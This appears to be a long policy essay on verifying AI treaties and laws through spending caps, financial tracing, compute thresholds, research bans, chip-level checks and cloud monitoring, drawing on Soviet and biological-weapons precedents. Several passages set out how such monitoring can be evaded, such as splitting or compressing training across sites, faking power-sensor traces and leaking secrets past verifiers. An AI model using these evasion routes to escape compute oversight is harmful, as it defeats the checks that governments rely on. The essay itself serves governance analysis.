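Ben Cottier and colleagues broke down the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, in their 2024 study *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They spread the price of the hardware over its useful life and counted the compute for experiments as well as for the final training run.

| Item | Share of development cost |
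|---|---|
| Research staff, including shares in the company | 29–49% |
| AI chips | 23–32% |
| Other server parts | 15–22% |
| Network between servers | 9–13% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

Hardware thus made up around half or more of the total, and energy very little. Doubling the price of electricity would barely affect a company's budget, even though power use is one of the easiest things for outsiders to see.

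Spending has since grown much larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Staff costs have grown too, and much of the pay is not in cash. OpenAI reportedly recorded about $2.5 billion of pay in shares in the first half of 2025. If a spending cap counted only cash, a company could stay within it by paying its researchers in shares.

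A hypothetical secret laboratory with 10,000 H100s and 100 researchers shows how much the total cost depends on prices. At Rahman's prices, a chip costs $25,000, the rest of its server $16,000 and its share of the network about $9,400. Each chip with its share of the server draws 1.3 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Researchers cost $1 million a year each, and the hardware lasts four years. Buildings and cooling would be extra.

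| Yearly cost | At market prices | State laboratory with old chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $62 million | $0 |
| Other server parts | $40 million | $0 |
| Network | $24 million | $0 |
| Electricity | $9 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $100 million | $5 million |
| Total | $235 million | $14 million |

In the right-hand column, the state bought the hardware before the accounting year began and pays its researchers $50,000 each, so the laboratory can do the same work for about 6% of the money. Conscripts caused the same problem in Soviet budgets, but it is worse here because most of the equipment no longer appears as an expense.

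Negotiators could avoid this by setting a standard price for every chip and every researcher, whatever the owner really paid. To calculate spending, inspectors would then have to count the chips and researchers and multiply by those prices. A programme could still choose its own mix of chips and staff, but the cap would be no easier to verify than separate limits on each. Financial accounts would only help to confirm the count.

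Falling compute prices would also loosen a cap set in dollars. Rahman uses an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 37% a year. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy nearly five times as much compute after five years, before counting any gain from better algorithms. Negotiators would need to lower the cap by 27% a year to keep compute constant. If a treaty slowed hardware improvement to 6% a year, as Rahman assumes for MIRI's draft, a fixed budget would buy only about a third more after five years.

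### What money trails can reveal

Even if money is hard to cap, investigators can follow it to a secret programme. In the 1920s, Captain Walter Lohmann ran secret funds for the German navy, which the Treaty of Versailles had stripped of submarines and aircraft. He used them to finance a submarine design office in the Netherlands, fast motorboats and aircraft development. He also invested in commercial ventures, including a film company called Phoebus, partly to raise more money.

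Phoebus lost heavily, and the navy secretly propped it up. In August 1927 the newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt* revealed where the money had come from. The scandal helped to force the defence minister, Otto Gessler, from office the following January. The reporters had followed the film company's finances, and might never have found the submarine office if Lohmann had spent his funds only on the navy. The government continued to pay for secret rearmament after the exposure, and put the spending under a small group of trusted officials and auditors.

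A covert AI programme would leave records with ordinary businesses, because it would have to buy chips, servers, transformers and cooling equipment, and pay builders and a power company. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, 100,000 H100s would use about $90 million of electricity a year. A supply that large normally requires a long-term contract and a new grid connection. Investigators could compare these purchases and question a firm that ordered cooling and power for thousands of chips but declared none.

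Rahman thinks such evidence is well suited to finding a training network spread over many small sites. Under the limits in MIRI's draft, a run on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, an open model released by Meta in 2024, would require about $441 million of hardware at 625 sites, or about $700,000 per site. Splitting the orders would not necessarily hide them, since banks already look for customers who break up large cash transactions to stay below reporting thresholds. Rahman suggests that the body enforcing an agreement could similarly audit organisations it suspects of undisclosed purchases.

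He expects purchases on this scale by private firms in market economies to be easy to detect. That is plausible for a firm that buys openly, but the smuggling cases show how long front companies can delay discovery. Public accounts also give limited information about buyers. In the quarter to July 2025, two direct customers provided 39% of Nvidia's revenue, and Nvidia named neither in its filing. Direct customers are often server builders or distributors, so even their names might not reveal who ended up with the chips.

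Analysts might try to find hidden purchases by subtracting all known sales from the chipmakers' total revenue. Some Western scholars estimated Soviet arms production similarly, by subtracting civilian deliveries from the output of the machine-building industry. Harrison warns that small errors in two large numbers become a large error in the difference between them. If chip sales came to $300 billion and analysts could account for them to within 1%, the remaining uncertainty would be $3 billion, enough to buy about 60,000 H100s with their servers and network.

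Financial evidence is least useful for detecting undisclosed government programmes. The United States publishes the total of its intelligence budgets, $106.3 billion for fiscal year 2024, but not how it divides the money among projects. The laboratory in the worked example would cost about 0.2% of that total, and neither a foreign analyst nor most members of Congress could find it in the published figure.

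A state that owns its suppliers can also order a chipmaker to deliver at a nominal price, or pay for a data centre through an energy ministry or a university. The Soviet government used civilian headings in the same way, and Harrison notes that many goods, such as fuel and building materials, had both civilian and military uses. Rahman accepts that no single method of this kind would defeat a determined state.

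Spending is hardest to trace when a state already owns the chips, because there is no new purchase to find. If the state also generates its own electricity, there is no power bill either. Financial investigators would do best to start before an agreement takes effect, while a state that planned to cheat would still be buying, and to keep the records they collect.

### Compute and revenue thresholds in law

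Several laws already use compute or money to decide which developers must follow special rules. Rahman lists an early American example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which was in force from October 2023 to January 2025. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. MIRI's draft would require registration of clusters more than 6,000 times smaller.

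Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing one.

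California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise for the state the risks from models they use internally. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

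The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have used a threshold of $100 million in compute spending to identify large developers. After negotiations with the governor, the final law instead adopted California's combination of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

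These laws impose duties rather than caps, so a company that crosses the threshold can train a model a thousand times larger if it meets those duties. An imprecise threshold is therefore more tolerable than in a treaty, because a developer just above it has to do some extra paperwork and testing instead of stopping work.

The thresholds also depend on developers' own reports. Only the developer has full records of its compute use, and regulators have no independent meter in its data centres. Authorities can demand documents and punish false statements, and employees can expose a false figure. These methods are reasonable for companies that operate openly and want to sell their products, but they offer little protection against an organisation that conceals the whole project.

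Revenue is easier to check, because companies already prepare accounts for investors and tax authorities, but a revenue threshold can miss a laboratory that sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. If it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would escape the heaviest Californian duties until it had customers. A secret laboratory that works only for its owner might never have customers, though a parent company's revenue would count towards the threshold.

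The Carnegie Endowment proposal by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would use research spending as the trigger and apply the rules to the whole company instead of to each large model. They argue that the size of one training run is becoming a worse guide to risk, since developers can improve a model after its initial training or let it use more compute when it answers. Some dangers also arise inside the company before it releases anything.

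Their trigger would catch a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, and it fits the evidence that most research compute goes on experiments. It would also have the same problems as DeepSeek's accounts. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, DeepSeek would fall below it even on the broadest figure in the table above, unless its salaries were enormous. Companies already separate research from other spending for tax and accounting, so regulators have a definition to start from. But those categories were not designed to show whether an engineer spent the day on a new training method or on making an existing model cheaper to run.

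These rules largely do not cover defence and classified work. The EU's Act does not apply to AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. California's law excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, and lets developers redact published documents to protect national security. American states also have little power to regulate the federal government's operations. A defence ministry's laboratory could therefore have a budget in the billions and train a model with far more than 10^26 FLOP without having to report the training run under either the European or the Californian law.

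## Limits on activities: the biological weapons ban and inspection of AI work

The European and Californian laws do not cover a defence ministry's laboratory, and a cap on its chips, staff or money would only limit its size. Governments could instead ban the dangerous work itself, whatever resources it uses. They did this for biological weapons in 1972, but one of the treaty's founding members later broke it on a huge scale.

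### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention does not limit how many laboratories, microbiologists or fermenters (the vats in which microbes grow) a country may have.

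The treaty did not create an inspection body. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and many officials doubted that such weapons had much military value.

The Soviet Union expanded its programme at about the time it joined the treaty. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products but also developed weapons. Biopreparat, army laboratories and institutes under other ministries eventually employed tens of thousands of people in total, with some estimates as high as 60,000.

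Western governments had suspicions but little proof. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and Western experts disagreed for years about whether to believe it. The programme's extent became known only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and described much more of the programme.

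American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Thanks to Pasechnik, they knew what to look for and found equipment that a vaccine maker would hardly need, including a chamber for testing how explosions spread germs. Their hosts said the work was defensive, which the treaty allows. A later agreement on mutual visits lapsed in the mid-1990s without Western experts ever seeing the Russian army's biological laboratories.

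### What a count of fermenters could have shown

A limit on inputs would probably have done no better, because the equipment was ordinary. The Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each. Later accounts put its capacity at 300 tonnes of anthrax in a production cycle of about 220 days. The Soviet Union also had a large civilian industry that grew microbes for animal feed, in vats many times the size of Stepnogorsk's fermenters.

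If a treaty had capped total Soviet fermenter capacity at 20 million litres, inspectors who could measure the total to within 1% could still have missed 200,000 litres, the entire capacity of the Stepnogorsk weapons plant. A cap low enough to rule out such a plant would have closed most of the animal feed industry. Counting staff would have had the same problem, since a weapons microbiologist has the same training as a vaccine researcher and may do both jobs.

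A count could still have helped inspectors decide where to look. By comparing each plant's capacity with its sales, they could have identified any factory able to make far more than it sold, then asked why it needed sealed rooms or bunkers. Such findings would have raised suspicion without proving a violation, because vaccine makers also use sealed rooms and keep spare capacity for epidemics.

An input limit suits AI chips much better than fermenters, because a handful of factories make the chips and a frontier programme needs thousands of them. But most uses of AI chips are harmless, as with fermenters, so governments that want to allow those uses have to find out what the chips are being used for.

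### A ban on AI research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, adds a research ban to its limits on training. It would restrict research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. The treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research may continue under supervision and which must stop. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host research that must stop.

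This rule depends on what the research would achieve rather than why someone is doing it, so a claim of peaceful intentions would be no defence. Permitted research could still cross the boundary by accident, for example if a cheaper way to train a medical model turned out to work just as well for a general one. The draft requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries.

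Inspectors would have to enforce the ban mainly by monitoring people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on closely related ones, and keep track of where they worked. Each country would also place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ around a million. If two officials spent a day a year with each person and worked 250 days, interviewing the 5,000 staff would take 40 officials. Interviewing the conference attendees would take 560, and the chip company employees 8,000. It is therefore feasible to interview the people who matter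 most. It is much less certain that they would tell the truth, and a state could train new researchers who were not on any list.

Banned research might also leave evidence in permitted work. The draft allows only approved techniques in mid-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar method in one of them would suggest that someone had done banned research. This check would not catch a team that kept its discovery secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that work on entirely new approaches to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

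American law offers a partial precedent. Since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. The courts never settled whether this is constitutional. The government sued the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979 to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Paying scientists to do other work has been less controversial than prohibiting research. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, and Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who lose their jobs.

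### Open research under Plan A

Plan A in the *AI 2040* scenario lets frontier research continue and relies on outsiders to watch it. Under its preferred regime, total research transparency, companies keep logs of their code, experiments and training runs, and American and Chinese auditors check that the logs are complete. The public can request nearly anything in the logs. They can also buy computing time in the same data centres and run their own experiments on the newest models. Model weights and some training data stay hidden from everyone, including the companies' own researchers.

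A METR employee argues in the blog Planned Obsolescence that outsiders with full access could notice problems they had not thought to ask about. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had just spent months preparing a report on the risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to send its questions in advance and show how each related to the risk of AI escaping control. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they liked. A friend of the employee compared this to auditing a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

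The same post acknowledges that the regime would wipe out some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. Its writer expects governments to settle for a weaker regime that relies on outside auditors. Plan A's two weaker regimes, filtered transparency and algorithmic security, would both place American and Chinese auditors inside the guarded research sites. Under filtered transparency, the auditors would approve the reports that leave the sites. Under algorithmic security, they would be shut in with the researchers, so their governments would depend on the judgment of auditors they could hardly question.

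The table compares what each of these rules requires inspectors to see.

| Rule | What inspectors must see | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's limits on training | Chip use at declared sites; code and data for mid-sized runs | Most ordinary use of existing models |
| MIRI's research ban | Researchers' jobs, interviews, work at high-risk organisations | Research unrelated to the ban |
| Total research transparency | Code, experiments and logs, which the public can also see | Model weights, some training data |
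| Filtered transparency | The same records, inside a guarded site | Whatever the two governments redact |
| Algorithmic security | The same records, seen by auditors who may not leave | Nearly everything, from anyone outside |
| Ban on all large-scale AI research | Declarations of compute and the sites themselves | Algorithms |

The strictest rule in the table, a ban on all large-scale research, requires one of the least intrusive inspections. Inspectors can look for activity of any kind and do not need to judge whether a particular experiment is safe. If some of the research were permitted, they would need to read the code.

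### Checking what declared chips compute

Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on training just by counting the chips in a declared data centre. A training run on 100,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed could reach the cap in MIRI's draft, 10^24 FLOP, in about seven hours. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off.

In Baker and colleagues' account, the owner declares which models, data and code the chips have used, preferably in a form that protects secrets. The verifier then checks that the declaration is true and that it covers everything the chips did. Full coverage matters because an accurate record of 90% of the work at that data centre would leave the equivalent of 10,000 chips unexplained.

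One way is to build a security feature into the chip that logs what code it ran and signs the log with a secret key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a report from a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy specialists, discusses chips that could report how much compute a job used without revealing private details. Baker and colleagues think such features could give the clearest view of a chip's work. But both sides would have to trust the manufacturer. China might suspect that Nvidia had given the US government a copy of the keys, which would let an American data centre forge its records.

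Separate monitoring devices avoid some of this problem, because both sides can examine them before installation. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, and sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. Some versions would work with existing chips.

The verifier can then re-run part of the work. The owner records each job's inputs and outputs, and the verifier picks jobs at random for a trusted computer to repeat. If the results differ, the record is false. Suppose the verifier repeats one job in every thousand. An owner who has faked 100 jobs has a 90% chance of escaping detection, but with 1,000 faked jobs the chance falls to 37%, and with 5,000 to less than 1%. A small trusted computer can therefore check a very large data centre. For this to work, the software must give exactly the same answer every time, which AI software often does not, but the company Thinking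 Machines reports that making it do so reduces its speed by only about 5%.

### Training jobs in the cloud

A government could also ask cloud companies to monitor their customers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines how to catch developers who split up or disguise a training run to stay below a legal threshold. Cloud companies already know which hardware each customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves in and out.

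Under the proposed method, the cloud company first flags a job as possible training if it uses many operations in total, runs very fast or needs very fast links between servers. It then adds up a customer's flagged jobs if they run one after another, or run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging single jobs from 10^24. They would also set a speed limit that makes a frontier run take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years means about 10^18 a second, or a little over 1,000 H100s at full speed.

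Many customers rent that many chips for ordinary work, so the method would raise plenty of false alarms. Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather inspect a harmless job than miss a dangerous one. They also point out that a developer can disguise a run with fake activity but cannot remove the computation the run needs.

They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical", having reasoned through possible evasions without testing the method on real workloads. They identify one case in which it fails. If separate sites could train one model while exchanging almost no data, the cloud companies would have no sign that the jobs belonged together. The experiments they cite used four sites with eight chips each. Covenant-72B was later trained across about twenty sites, which exchanged compressed updates once every 30 training steps, over 4,000 times less data than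 sending everything at every step. Each update would still be about two gigabytes, which a company could notice if it knew what to look for, but plenty of ordinary customers send files of that size.

The method also depends on knowing who the customers are, which a front company can conceal. More importantly, it needs a cloud company willing to report on its customers. That suits enforcing a domestic law, but a state running a secret project in its own data centre is both the customer and the cloud company, and would report nothing.

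### Unsolved problems

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on what chips compute, but that determined cheats could probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices until research advances. Their RAND working paper, which had not been through peer review, draws on existing studies and 18 interviews with experts. It lists several gaps:

- **Chip features:** verifiers need a way to check code that its owner has deliberately made hard to read, and to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.
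- **Network taps:** they need to show from the recorded traffic that the chips ran only the declared job.
- **Sensors and re-runs:** they need to predict how much power an honest job would use, and to spot code or data designed to fool a partial re-run.

The working paper outlines a plausible solution to each problem it identifies, but many of the devices do not exist yet and nobody has seriously tried to break them. Harack and colleagues expect such checks to take a few years of serious effort, but think existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements.

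In July 2026 a self-described non-expert reviewed Plan A's methods for checking that chips run existing models and do not train new ones. He set a target of making secret training on those chips 1,000 times slower. The forecasters' most optimistic estimate is that 0.1% of the world's chips would escape monitoring, so slowing training on the monitored chips by more than that would achieve little.

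Plan A would remove the fast links between racks of chips and restrict the remaining ones. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion parameters would take more than a day, but Covenant-72B's compression would reduce this to about 46 minutes. A developer who sent an update after every five minutes of computing would then train only about ten times more slowly than normal. Nobody knows whether such compression works at frontier scale. Video is a further difficulty, because a data centre that generates video for customers has to send out far more data than one that generates text.

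Regularly erasing the racks' memory would stop a secret run from accumulating progress. In an early test, provably erasing one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unerased. A specialist who worked on the scheme said that moving the storage drives out of the racks would solve the problem of unerased memory and might cut the time to 43 minutes.

The reviewer also asked how a verifier who re-runs a job would know whether the program was training a model. The specialist proposed allowing only approved programs and models, so that the verifier need only check them against a list. This works if the list is short and changes slowly, but it would be awkward for companies that update their software every week.

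Re-running jobs can also expose the owner's secrets to the verifier. Engineers might limit the data leaking from the verifier's computer to about a kilobit a second. Stealing a trillion-parameter model at that rate would take 250 years, but a new training method that fits in 100 kilobytes of text would leak in about 13 minutes. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle avoid this by showing that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents. In the reviewer's own small experiments, producing such a proof took over a million times as long as the calculation. He thought that might be tolerable if the verifier asked for very few proofs, but specialists told the Plan A contributor that long conversations would increase the overhead by several more orders of magnitude.

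Power sensors may be easier to fool than they appear. The reviewer asked an AI model to train a small neural network so that a plot of the chip's power use over time drew the outline of a reclining man. The model did a decent job, and it really did train the network. A developer with that much control could presumably imitate a chatbot's power use.

### What inspection gives away

Even a method that worked perfectly might reveal too much for a government to accept. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons by agreement. A state will only restrain itself if it can see that its rival is doing the same. But the inspections that provide this assurance also show the rival's weaknesses, which could help an enemy attack or put pressure on it. If assurance requires at least a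 certain amount of openness, m_min, and security allows at most m_max, then an agreement is possible only when

m_min ≤ m_max.

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as one of their main cases. The Iraqi government had reason to fear that inspectors looking for banned weapons would also learn where to find its leaders and how weak its defences were.

The same problem helped prevent inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have introduced declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said the visits would endanger military and commercial secrets yet reveal too little to catch cheats.

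Counting chips reveals how much computing power a country has and where the chips are. An enemy could use this to plan an air strike, but satellites already show the largest sites. Inspecting research reveals the methods themselves, which a rival can copy at once. It can also reveal that a country is further behind than it claimed, which may tempt rivals to take advantage, or that it is close to a breakthrough, which may make them feel they must act first. These are reasons to expect governments to accept chip counts sooner than research inspections.

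To widen the range of acceptable agreements, MIRI's draft would give inspectors less physical access at military and intelligence data centres than at other sites, and rely more on automated checks. This makes the treaty easier for generals to accept, but it also leaves the weakest inspections where a state would most naturally hide a covert programme.

### Harmless and dangerous uses of the same chips

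The case against relying on counts is that they do not show whether work is dangerous. Ten thousand chips might be used to forecast the weather, answer customers' questions or train a model that helps people make weapons, and a cap applies equally to all three. A cap low enough to rule out the weapons model would also prevent much of the harmless work, just as a tight limit on fermenters would have prevented much of the Soviet Union's animal feed production. A higher cap would permit all three uses.

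Inspecting activities avoids this only if inspectors can recognise a dangerous activity. Baker and colleagues caution that verifying compliance with a technical rule, such as a maximum number of operations in training, does not show that the rule prevents the harm it is meant to prevent, which has to be established separately.

The distinction between training a new model and running an existing one is the easiest to verify, but it may be becoming less useful. Scher and colleagues wrote that in August 2025 running existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. Sensors cannot easily distinguish chips running such a model for research from chips running it for customers. A verifier would have to read what the model was working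 on, which is close to reading the laboratory's research notes. Scher and colleagues warn that such monitoring may become more expensive, or even impossible, as models improve.

### Monitoring for warning, without a cap

A 2026 proposal drops the limits and keeps the monitoring. Each country would let the other see enough to know whether a dangerous advance was near. Governments could agree on this without first deciding how much compute is safe, which nobody knows, and they would not have to renegotiate a cap whenever algorithms improved.

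The monitoring could cover fairly general quantities, such as how much compute a country uses for training and how much for running models. A sudden shift of many chips from customer service to research would be a warning even if nobody outside knew what the research was about. Such monitoring would reveal more than a count of chips but much less than full access to the research would.

The warning would have to come quickly. Suppose a burst of AI-driven progress took two weeks, as it might in the collapse that Davidson fears for 2033. If the two countries exchanged reports every 30 days, the whole burst would more likely than not begin and end between two reports. With weekly reports, the other side would learn of it after three and a half days on average and have about ten and a half days left. Continuous measurement would give earlier warning, but it requires tamper-proof devices that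 engineers have not yet built.

Governments would also have to decide how to respond to a warning. Without a cap, a country that increased its research would have broken no rule, so its rival would have no agreed grounds for sanctions. The rival might speed up its own programme in response, and false alarms could cause the race that the monitoring was supposed to prevent. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 might give them a way to ask questions first.

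Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here too. Each country would expose some of its weaknesses and get only information in return, not a promise of restraint. That could still be worthwhile for a government that mainly fears being surprised, but one that was secretly ahead would lose more than it gained. The arrangement would also provide no warning about chips that the other country had never declared.
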